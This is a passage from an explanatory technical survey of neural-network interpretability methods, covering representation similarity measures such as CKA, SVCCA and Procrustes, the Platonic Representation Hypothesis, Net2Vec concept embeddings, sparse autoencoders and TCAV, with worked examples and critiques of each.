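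Morcos and colleagues then trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with one fixed set of random labels, which a network can only memorise. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels resembled each other more than the memorising networks did. The memorising networks resembled each other no more than they resembled the networks trained on correct labels, even though they had all memorised the same answers. Every network had the same layer sizes and received the same images, so chance similarity can't easily explain the difference between the groups.

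They also found that wider networks resembled each other more. They compared a random subset of 128 filters from each network so that layer size would not distort the result. Among these networks, those with higher test accuracy were also closer to each other, with a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and distance.

### Comparing pairs of images

CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed instead, doesn't pair off directions. For each layer it computes how alike every two images are, by multiplying their activations neuron by neuron and adding up the products. It then measures how well the two resulting tables of likeness agree. With X and Y as the two layers' activation tables, after subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

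CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared products between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other, which turns out to equal the agreement between the two tables of likeness. In the rotated example, where one network has the neurons x and y and the other has x + y and x − y, CKA is 1. If one network has x and y and the other has x and ten times y, the canonical correlations are still 1 but CKA drops to 0.71.

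Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten copies of a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy and counted how often it was the corresponding layer. They repeated the test on Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German.

| Measure | Correct matches, convolutional network | Correct matches, Transformer |
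| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain canonical correlation | 1.4% | 94.9% |
| SVCCA | 9.9% | 89.5% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 76.0% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 86.0% |

The convolutional network had nine layers to choose from, so guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time. None of the measures based on canonical correlation did much better. The best, a version of SVCCA that averages the squared correlations, was right 15.1 percent of the time, and changing SVCCA's cut-off didn't help. In the Transformer, however, every measure did well and linear CKA was not the best. One likely reason is that the Transformer's layers all have the same width, while the convolutional network's widths differ and the chance formula favours the widest layer. The test may therefore have measured sensitivity to layer size as much as the ability to recognise what a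 layer learned.

CKA has also revealed a fault that another method confirmed. Kornblith and colleagues made a convolutional network eight times as deep by repeating its layers, and CKA showed that more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. Classifiers fitted to each layer's activations stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers seemed to add nothing.

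### What a high CKA can hide

CKA adds up the squared correlations between every principal direction in one layer and every principal direction in the other, weighting each by the product of the two directions' variances. A few high-variance directions can therefore determine the score. Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 100, and each also has 100 directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other layer. The shared direction carries half of each layer's variance. CKA is 10,000/10,100, or 0.99, although the layers agree in only one direction out of 101. The average canonical correlation would be about 0.01, given enough images to rule out chance.

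Kornblith and colleagues compared two trained copies of their network and found that, in the 64-neuron layer just before the output, the copies agreed in only about ten dimensions. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so the copies may have had little in common in that layer beyond what they needed to tell the classes apart.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) measured how much damage CKA can miss. The researchers deleted principal directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with those with the least variance, until the CKA distance between the damaged layer and the original exceeded the distance between two copies of BERT trained from different starting weights. They also fitted a classifier to the remaining activations to tell positive from negative film reviews. Its accuracy was 80 percent before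 any directions were deleted, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

| Measure | Directions deleted before it registers a difference | Review accuracy at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Orthogonal Procrustes, an older method, rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Projection-weighted CCA was the most sensitive on this test but failed the opposite one. By its measure, the seventh layers of two BERT copies were farther apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network.

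CKA can also fall sharply when almost nothing has changed. Suppose a layer has 100 equally strong, uncorrelated directions across 1,000 images. Its CKA with an exact copy is 1. If one image's activations in the copy move farther and farther away, CKA falls towards 0.01, even though the activations for the other 999 images stay the same. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, credits Davari and colleagues with showing in 2023 that CKA can be too sensitive to outliers and to fairly small transformations. Multiplying one neuron's activations by ten, as in the earlier example, also lowers CKA, but the network's output stays the same if the next layer divides its weights for that neuron by ten.

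CKA scores also include some chance similarity. For two unrelated Gaussian layers with p equally variable neurons each, the score is roughly p/(n + p), where n is the number of images. With 100 neurons, that is 0.09 for 1,000 images and 0.33 for 200. This happens partly because the table of likeness also compares each image with itself, which gives a large positive number in any layer. Kutlu uses an unbiased estimator that sets these entries to zero and adjusts the rest of the formula. Such an estimator matters most when researchers average over small batches of images to save memory, as in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), because the bias is larger with fewer images.

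### Testing the measures against behaviour

The test of matching layers assumes that corresponding layers are the most alike. Ding and colleagues wanted a standard that didn't depend on this kind of assumption. They collected sets of representations that differed in layer, starting weights or number of deleted directions, and measured how well each one performed on a task, such as classifying sentences. A good similarity measure should put two representations further apart the more their performance differs.

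In these benchmarks, which covered 30,480 examples, Procrustes performed consistently well, while CKA and canonical correlation showed the weaknesses described above. One set tested whether the measures could predict how networks would differ on data unlike their training data, and none did significantly better than chance. Two networks with a high similarity score may therefore still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

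Model stitching tests similarity more directly. It feeds the output of one network's early layers into another network's later layers through a small trained connection, and checks whether the combined network still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares stitching with CKA on CIFAR-10 and on 100 ImageNet classes, and finds CKA harder to interpret because its values have no intuitive meaning. The researchers also generated inputs that the first network represents in the same way as the originals. On those inputs, CKA could differ considerably from the similarity measured by stitching. Stitching can also give the wrong result, because the trained connection may make up for some of the differences between the networks.

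A score also depends on the images used to compute it. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) examines whether models that score as similar on one dataset also do so on another. The models' training objective strongly influenced whether the similarity carried over, while their architecture and size mattered less.

### Correcting for chance

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models grow and train on more varied tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data. As evidence, they compared image models with language models trained only on text. The more capable the language model was, the more its representations of captions resembled an image model's representations of the matching pictures.

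Larger models also have more neurons and more layers, and both can raise a similarity score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling. They break the pairing between pictures and captions, compute the score again, and repeat this many times. If τ is the score that only about 5 percent of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

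(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17, while a perfect score remains 1.

Similarity scores also need a correction for depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the best match. Two models with 2 layers each have 4 pairs to compare, while two with 128 layers each have 16,384, so the larger search will find a higher maximum by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and record the best match after every shuffle. When they corrected each pair separately in tests on random data, the maximum still grew with depth.

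They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison, using 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. Some models had eight times as many neurons per layer as there were samples. At that ratio, unrelated Gaussian layers would have a CKA of about 0.89. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, and shuffling measures it directly.

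| Measure | Correlation with language ability, raw | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last of these measures finds each sample's ten nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many they share. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, whatever the models' width. According to Kutlu, this was Huh and colleagues' main measure for comparing vision with language, so their main evidence still holds after calibration, but the apparent trend in SVCCA and CKA scores disappeared. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models that agreed on every distance would also agree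 on every neighbour.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. Shared neighbours is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the shortest network of links that connects all the samples, known as a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links the two trees share. After calibration, all 204 pairings shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size.

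When You and colleagues also required the distances to agree, both scores fell. At one setting, where a shared link counts for 0.39 if it is 10 percent longer in one model than in the other, the neighbour measure kept 39.2 percent of its original value and the tree measure kept 34.9 percent. A stricter rule is bound to lower the scores, but this one also made them rise less steeply with model size. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which samples are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart they are.

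The evidence for the global half of that claim is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each sample to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. The tree measure therefore partly measures shared neighbours, which helps explain why the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairings.

### Noise and missing information

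Even a score corrected for chance can be too low, because captions are incomplete. Two people describing the same picture mention different things, and a language model represents those differences along with the scene. Kutlu estimates the effect by comparing several captions of the same scene. The observed CKA is then the agreement between the two models' average representations of each scene, multiplied by two reliability factors between 0 and 1, one for each model's input.

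Kutlu compared the image model DINOv2-g with 16 language models on 3,200 photographs and 5,000 video clips. On the clips, a small sentence encoder with 22 million parameters had a raw CKA 0.097 higher than the best of three language models with about 7 billion parameters. The encoder led because it was more consistent, with a reliability factor of 0.577 against 0.350 for Pythia-6.9B. After correcting for this difference, its CKA was 0.516, lower than Pythia's 0.546. As a check, Kutlu used only two captions per clip to predict the CKA for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions, with a mean error of at most 0.004.

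The trend with size was also less regular than the Platonic hypothesis suggests. On the photographs, raw CKA rose with size in the BLOOM family of language models, barely rose in Qwen2.5, and fell in Pythia. Kutlu also cites a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues, which found that the agreement Huh and colleagues measured on about a thousand samples drops markedly in larger samples. It also found that newer models don't show the rise with scale. Some drop is expected when agreement is measured by shared neighbours. The ten nearest pictures out of a million are much more alike than the ten nearest out of a thousand, so two networks must make finer distinctions to agree on them.

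Noise in the training data can drive networks apart too. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, analysed pairs of simple linear networks that learn the same rule from separate noisy datasets. If S is the ratio of signal to noise and α is the number of training examples divided by the number of input features, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

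ρ = S / ( S + 1/(α − 1) ) when α is above 1
ρ = αS / ( S + 1/(1 − α) ) when α is below 1

With equal signal and noise and 200 input features, the correlation is about 0.17 for 100 training examples, close to zero for 200, 0.5 for 400 and 0.91 for 2,200. At 200 examples, the network has just enough freedom to fit every training answer exactly, including the noise, which differs between the two datasets. Umar and Laio found the same dependence on noise and sample size in nonlinear networks and on real data, using a measure based on neighbours. Networks that agreed more did not always perform better on new data, so the correlation of −0.96 that Morcos and colleagues found is not a general rule.

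Vision and language models may learn different representations even with more data and larger models if pictures and words contain different information. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that no linear map can match the two representations. Such a map exists only if every linear relation between concepts in one representation also holds in the other. They tested this with 15,455 analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", representing each concept either by its word or by an average over several pictures. The text models placed the right answer among their top ten more than 75 percent of the time, compared with less than 45 percent for the vision models.

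Their other evidence is less convincing. They measured how much models differ on the similarity of two scenes, setting the difference between two text models to 1. A vision model and a text model differed by 3.3, but the same vision model differed by 10.9 from the vision half of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions together. The measured difference therefore can't mainly reflect the difference between images and text.

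The mathematical condition is also easy to satisfy by accident. The analogies involve 746 concepts, and a vision model that represents each image with 768 or more numbers can make all their vectors linearly independent. An exact linear map to any text model would then exist, for the same reason that canonical correlations reach 1 when neurons outnumber images. A better test is whether a map fitted on some concepts works for others. Gideoni and colleagues report this kind of failure in models that join a vision network to a language network. If a concept was missing from the paired training data, the combined model failed to recognise it, even though both networks had already learned it.

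## How does Net2Vec measure whether one filter or many encode a concept?

Net2Vec starts from labelled concepts, whereas SVCCA and CKA can show that two layers have something in common but not what it is. Net2Vec compares how well a layer's best single filter and a weighted combination of its filters find a concept in new images. If the combination does clearly better, no single filter captures everything the layer encodes about that concept.

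### Scoring one filter

The single-filter half of this comparison comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They treat each filter as a detector that marks part of an image, and compare the marked part with the region that people labelled. They first run all the BRODEN images through a finished network and record each filter's activation at every position. Each filter then gets its own threshold T, which its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in all images. After enlarging the filter's activation map to the size of the labels, they mark every pixel above the threshold. If M is the marked region in an image and C is the region labelled with the concept, the filter's score is

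IoU = Σ |M ∩ C| / Σ |M ∪ C|

with both sums running over the images. Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector for a concept if this score is above 0.04.

That is a low threshold. If the filter marks 100 pixels and the label covers 100 pixels, they need to share only 8. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The researchers also checked the labels with human raters, using AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers. Among the filters that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels in the fifth layer, compared with 91 percent of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 percent of the automatic labels and 82 percent of the human ones.

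BRODEN merges five older datasets. Most of its labels for objects, parts and materials mark regions of an image, while a scene or texture label applies to the whole image. Every pixel also has one of eleven colour names. The average number of images per label ranges from 38 for scenes to 59,250 for colours, with 854 for parts.

The threshold also limits the IoU a filter can reach for concepts that cover many pixels. Each pixel has one of the eleven colours, so an average colour covers about 9 percent of pixels. A filter marks only about 0.5 percent, so even if every pixel it marked had the right colour, its IoU would be 0.5/9, or about 0.055.

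### Weighting the filters together

For segmentation, the task of outlining a concept, Net2Vec uses the same thresholds but learns one weight per filter. At each position, the predicted mask is

M = σ( w₁·[A₁ > T₁] + … + w_K·[A_K > T_K] )

where A₁ is the first filter's activation, K is the number of filters, and each square bracket is 1 if the filter exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A position counts as part of the concept if M is above 0.5, which means that the weighted sum is above zero.

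Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a fur filter, 1 for an ear filter and −3 for a grass filter. Where the fur and ear filters both respond, the sum is 3 and M is 0.95. Where the fur and grass filters both respond, the sum is −1 and M is 0.27, so the position doesn't count as dog. Using a single filter is the special case in which one weight is positive and all the others are zero.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

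loss = −average of [ α·M·C + (1 − α)·(1 − M)·(1 − C) ]

over all pixels in the training images that contain the concept. C is now 1 for a pixel with the concept and 0 for one without it, and α is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept fills. For a concept that fills 1 percent of the image, α is 0.99, so each concept pixel counts 99 times as much as a background pixel.

This loss resembles cross-entropy, the standard loss for such problems, but has no logarithms. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, call it "pseudo-BCE" and note that it makes the fitting problem non-convex, so training can stop at a poor solution. The problem is worst where the prediction is most wrong. If M is 0.01 at a pixel that shows a dog, cross-entropy pushes the weighted sum upwards a hundred times as hard as this loss does.

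The starting weights can therefore decide the result. Mikriukov and colleagues used the same loss to fit vectors to single images. In one layer of DETR, an object detector, 96.6 percent of the fits ended with no overlap when every weight started at 1, compared with 1.2 percent when every weight started at 0. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the layer didn't encode the concepts.

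Net2Vec's other task is classification, which means predicting whether an image contains the concept anywhere. Here each filter contributes its average activation over all positions, without a threshold:

f = σ( b + w₁·mean(A₁) + … + w_K·mean(A_K) )

Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, give the loss for this task, which is ordinary cross-entropy:

loss = −average of [ y·log f + (1 − y)·log(1 − f) ]

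where y is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. They balance the images with and without the concept, so guessing would be right half the time. In BRODEN, 682 concepts have labels suitable for segmentation and 1,189 for classification.

Net2Vec uses only weighted sums in both tasks. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, explain why with an extreme case. People can label a dog from the pixels alone, so a sufficiently flexible classifier could find dogs in the output of a network that only copied its input. A weighted sum can do much less, so its success is better evidence that the layer itself extracted the concept. However, this restriction means Net2Vec can miss a concept that the layer encodes nonlinearly.

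To find out how many filters it takes to encode a concept, Fong and Vedaldi first fit a weight for every filter in the layer. They then keep the F filters with the largest absolute weights and fit new weights for those filters alone.

### Pooled overlap and single images

The IoU formula adds up the pixels from all images before dividing. Suppose the marked and labelled regions together cover 100 pixels in one photograph, and 90 of those pixels lie in both regions. In another photograph, the regions together cover 10 pixels and don't overlap. The pooled IoU is 90/110, or 0.82, while the average of the two separate scores, 0.9 and 0, is 0.45.

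A filter can thus get a high pooled score from large, close-up dogs while missing every small one. This is harder to notice when the illustrations are the images with the filter's strongest responses, because those are likely to be the easy cases. Fong and Vedaldi therefore also compute the IoU of each image. To choose illustrations, they rank the images with an IoU above zero and show one at each decile.

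Even the best single filter for a concept may respond most strongly to images that don't show the concept. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the best single filter for "train" is filter 96, but the first train appears only at rank 27 among the images that activate the filter most. The top images for the learned combination of filters fit the concept better, although they include buses and a washing machine.

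Net2Vec computes segmentation scores only on images that contain the concept, so filter 96 can be the best filter for trains and still respond more strongly to other things. Suppose a filter marks 60 of the 100 horse pixels in the horse photographs and no other pixels in them, but also marks 200 cow pixels in the cow photographs. Net2Vec would give it 60/100, or 0.60, for "horse". Network Dissection also counts images that show other objects, so it would give 60/300, or 0.20. Both scores are called IoU, but they are not interchangeable.

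### How often a combination does better

Fong and Vedaldi chose the best single filter and fitted the combination's weights on training images, then compared the scores on separate validation images. The learned combination equalled or beat the best single filter for 91.6 percent of the segmentation concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 75.7 percent in its fifth. The largest gains were about 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in classification accuracy.

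Part of the combination's advantage comes from the thresholds. A single filter can mark only about 0.5 percent of all positions, while the first layer's 64 filters can together mark up to 32 percent, which matters for colours and other large concepts. A fairer comparison would also choose the best threshold for each single filter and concept. The percentages also count ties. For some concepts, the best first-layer filter scores 0.0000, so a combination can equal it without finding the concept.

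The remaining 24.3 percent of concepts in the fifth layer, about 166, are not evidence that one filter encodes a whole concept. A single filter is a special case of a combination, so a combination with the right weights would do at least as well. If the combination scores lower, its weights must have been fitted poorly or don't carry over to new images.

Fong and Vedaldi find that most of the failed concepts fill only around 1 percent of an image. A fifth-layer activation map has 13 by 13 positions, so such a concept covers fewer than two of them. Other concepts fail because they have too few training examples. In the classification task, most of the failed concepts have fewer than 100.

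Concepts also differ in how many filters they need. Segmentation of airplanes and sofas kept improving as the researchers added filters. Scores for birds and cows peaked at a small number of filters and then fell slightly, while the score for television monitors fell a lot. Bottles and chairs scored poorly throughout and did best with one filter. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to overfitting and to images drawn from more than one source dataset. In the classification task, average accuracy levelled off at about 40 to 50 filters in every convolutional layer, including the fifth, which has 256. Mikriukov and colleagues still use a 16-filter version of Net2Vec as a baseline for segmenting objects on newer networks, following Fong and Vedaldi's recommendation.

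These numbers depend on ranking filters by the absolute value of their weights, which can differ from how useful each filter is on its own. The filter with the largest weight usually also has the best individual score, but Fong and Vedaldi report a few exceptions. In the dog example, the grass filter has the largest weight in absolute value, −3, because it is good at ruling positions out. The procedure would keep it first, although it finds no dogs by itself. Two nearly identical filters can also split a weight between them, so that both rank lower than either would alone. A smaller set of filters might therefore do as well as the top F.

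### Filters that serve several concepts

Thirteen filters in the fifth layer had an IoU above 0.15 for more than one concept, on both training and validation images. The validation scores of four of them show that concepts share a filter for different reasons.

| Filter | Concepts and IoU |
| --- | --- |
| 66 | sheep 0.21, horse 0.21, cow 0.20 |
| 32 | swimming pool 0.31, aquarium 0.26, pool table 0.26 |
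| 206 | viaduct 0.17, aqueduct 0.15 |
| 248 | labyrinth 0.28, swirly 0.18, bicycle 0.18, steering wheel 0.15, paisley 0.15 |

Viaducts and aqueducts look much the same, so filter 206 may well respond to one kind of structure that BRODEN gives two names. Filter 66 seems to respond to the torso of a farm animal, and filter 248 to circular, swirling patterns. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that such filters may each respond to one coherent thing that has no clear label. So a filter with several BRODEN labels doesn't necessarily have several unrelated functions. Bau and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because a filter that perfectly detects something absent from BRODEN gets a low score.

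A simple count of shared filters exaggerates the sharing further. Filter 19 in the first layer is the best single filter for 25 concepts, with scores from 0.25 for "aquarium" to 0.0000 for "base". Only seven of the 25 scores exceed Bau and colleagues' low cut-off of 0.04. Each of the 682 concepts must have a best filter, and the first layer has only 64 filters, so each filter is best for 10.7 concepts on average, even if none of them detects anything well.

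### The nearest neighbour of "dog"

The learned weights form a concept vector, which Fong and Vedaldi also call an embedding. They compare two such vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With the same network and labelled images, the concept nearest to "dog" is "cat" when the vectors come from segmentation, but "muzzle" when they come from classification.

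Segmentation and classification favor different weights. A segmentation vector for "dog" has to separate dogs from their surroundings in photographs of dogs. Weights that also mark cats cause few errors, because few of those photographs contain a cat. But the vector for "muzzle" has to exclude the rest of the dog's body, which the vector for "dog" has to include. In classification, similar weights can predict both concepts, because a photograph with a visible muzzle very often contains a dog. Weights that also respond to cats now cause errors if cats appear in the images without dogs.

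Clusters of the concept vectors also seem to depend on the task. Under segmentation, "mountain" is grouped with "rock", "cliff", "ruins", "trench" and "badlands", which look like mountains. Under classification, it is grouped with "water", "boat", "sea", "sand" and "land", which appear in the same pictures. Similarly, a two-dimensional map of the classification vectors puts birds near airplanes and separates the outdoor animals from cats and dogs. Whether "dog" is closer to "cat" or to "muzzle" therefore depends on the task that produced the vectors.

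Fong and Vedaldi also add and subtract concept vectors. The nearest concept to "grass + blue − green" is "sky", but the cosine is only 0.17, an angle of about 80 degrees. In a layer with 256 filters, the cosine between two random vectors is typically around 0.06, and the best match among 682 random vectors would reach about 0.2, so the size of the cosine is no evidence of a relation. It is more interesting that the nearest of hundreds of concepts was "sky", which makes sense.

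One sensible answer could still come from luck or from picking an example that worked. A convincing test would fix a large set of such sums in advance and count the correct answers, as Gideoni and colleagues did with 15,455 analogies. Mikriukov and colleagues nonetheless cite a similar sum from Net2Vec, in which "tree" is roughly "wood" plus "green", as evidence that convolutional networks represent concepts as combinations of other concepts.

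### Comparing networks through named concepts

Filters in two networks don't correspond one to one, so comparing concept vectors weight by weight is meaningless. But if both networks have vectors for "dog", "cat" and "boat", we can check whether "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "boat" in each. Fong and Vedaldi used such distances between named concepts to compare 24 embedding spaces. CKA works similarly but uses pairs of images rather than pairs of concepts, so it can't show by itself which concepts account for a difference.

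The same procedure can compare a network with a source that never processes images. Fong and Vedaldi included WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, and Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from the text around it. For WordNet, they gave each concept a list of 1,664 entries, one for each node they needed from the hierarchy. An entry is nonzero if its node lies on the path to that concept, so two kinds of animal share most of their nonzero entries. They trained 100-number Word2Vec vectors on English Wikipedia. Both sources contained 501 of the concepts that had segmentation labels, which gives about 125,000 pairs of concepts.

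Problems with the vectors also affect the comparison. A poorly fitted vector for a small object puts that object in the wrong place, and vectors from segmentation and classification can make one network look like two. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes Net2Vec as a method for comparing whole feature spaces rather than for analysing individual components.

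*Net2Vec* needs a label for every concept it compares. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) avoids the need for labels by factorising each network's activations on patches of 100 images, much as Olah and colleagues did with the positions in a single photograph. It applies this method to residual networks and to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The method can find shared patterns that nobody thought to label, but a person then has to work out what they are.

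### Newer networks and learned units

Schwalbe and colleagues fitted Net2Vec vectors in seven networks, including vision transformers and object detectors. They replaced the original loss with weighted cross-entropy, which they consider more stable, and dropped the activation thresholds. They cut objects out of test images, pasted them onto new backgrounds and measured the IoU again. The table gives the percentage change in IoU relative to a mixture of backgrounds, averaged over the seven networks.

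| Concept | Field | Botanical garden | Indoors | Machinery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | −1.9 | −2.5 | +8.4 | −0.3 |
| Horse | +8.0 | +1.9 | −12.5 | −15.1 |
| Train | +14.8 | +0.6 | −22.8 | −32.5 |
| Potted plant | +0.8 | −16.5 | +2.0 | −10.7 |

A drop can have causes other than the vector including the background. Machinery scenes are cluttered, which makes most objects harder to outline. A botanical garden is full of plants, and a vector for potted plants may mark them even though the label covers only the pasted one. Cats and horses are better evidence that vectors include the background, because the same indoor scenes help with cats and hurt with horses, in line with where people usually photograph them.

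When Schwalbe and colleagues refitted the vectors on images with random backgrounds, the vectors changed considerably and worked better on new backgrounds. Some of the dependence on background therefore came from the photographs used to define the concept, and any that remained could come from the network itself. So a Net2Vec vector depends on the example images as well as the task.

Other researchers still label single neurons. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labels them layer by layer in vision transformers and keeps only those with reliable labels. Labels can be unreliable. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect, which names neurons with the help of a model trained on images and text, to between 100 and 50,000 probe images. One neuron's label switched between "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles" depending on the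 number of images. Bau and colleagues had defended the neuron basis by showing that a random rotation of a layer removes most of its detectors, but that doesn't mean each concept has its own neuron.

There may be too many concepts for each to have its own filter. According to *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the image model DINOv2, the linear representation hypothesis holds that a model contains many more features than neurons, stored as nearly perpendicular directions. Much recent work therefore learns the directions first and names them afterwards. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) names its learned directions with BRODEN labels and sometimes finds several directions that detect the same concept.

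The usual tool for learning such directions is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Ideally, each unit would stand for one concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ask Net2Vec's question about these units, using the image models CLIP and DINOv2. For each labelled attribute, such as a bird's striped belly, they compare the best single unit with a group of up to three, which counts as active if any of its units is active.

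Their procedure adds a unit only if it improves the match, which gives larger groups an advantage. Larger autoencoders also have an advantage, because they offer more units to choose from. Klotz and colleagues correct for both by subtracting the score that an untrained autoencoder gets from the same procedure. On CLIP, groups still matched the attributes better than single units for all four types of autoencoder. But the groups scored well below a linear classifier that, like Net2Vec, uses every dimension of the original activations at once.

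The researchers then tested whether the matched units follow the attribute itself. They used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, while keeping the bird, pose and background the same. Units that encode spots should switch on, and those that encode a plain breast should switch off. In one common type of autoencoder, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 units, but the response to these edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The additional units responded to something that tends to accompany the attribute in photographs, which the labels alone could not distinguish from the attribute itself.

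## How does TCAV test whether a concept matters to a class?

Net2Vec measures how well a layer encodes a concept, but not whether the network uses it. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) checks whether moving a layer's activations slightly in the direction of a concept, such as stripes, raises the score that the rest of the network gives to a class, such as "zebra". The result is a number between 0 and 1 for each combination of concept, class and layer.

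### From example images to a score

The researcher first collects a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes, and the images can come from outside its training data. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from an image search engine.

Both sets then pass through the network up to a chosen layer, where a linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of activations. Its boundary is a line if the layer has two neurons, a plane if it has three and a hyperplane if it has more. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the concept images. According to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026), the original software fits a linear support vector machine by default, a classifier whose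 boundary depends on the examples closest to it. Other versions use logistic regression, or skip the classifier and take the difference between the two groups' average activations.

In a convolutional layer, TCAV gives each filter a separate weight at every position, while Net2Vec has one weight per filter. For a layer with 256 filters and 13-by-13 maps, TCAV has 43,264 weights and Net2Vec has 256. The extra weights make it even easier for the classifier to separate two groups by chance.

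The next step uses images of the class. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for image x, let h be the function that the rest of the network computes from those activations to the class score, and let v be the CAV. The concept sensitivity of the image is

S(x) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [ h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x)) ] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the class score rises with each neuron's activation. Simonyan and colleagues' heatmap uses the same kind of derivative with respect to the pixels, which gives a value for every pixel. Here the result is one value per image. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this value is positive:

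TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

Suppose a layer has two neurons, the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), and five zebra photographs have the following gradients.

| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | Concept sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 | −0.2 |
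| 5 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.3 + 0.08 | 0.38 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. This means that a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra score of 80 percent of the photographs. The TCAV score doesn't measure the size of those increases, so it doesn't show that stripes account for 80 percent of the zebra score.

Multiplying every gradient by 100 makes the network a hundred times as sensitive to stripes, but the TCAV score stays at 0.8. Multiplying only the fourth gradient by 100 would lower the average sensitivity from about 0.36 to −3.6, and the score would still be 0.8. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take the size of the sensitivities into account.

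A network that barely responds to anything can still get extreme TCAV scores, because only the signs of the derivatives count. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on skin images with shuffled melanoma labels, which left it nothing about melanoma to learn. Its outputs on real images had a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the real melanoma classifiers, yet its largest TCAV effect was 83 percent of the median for those classifiers.

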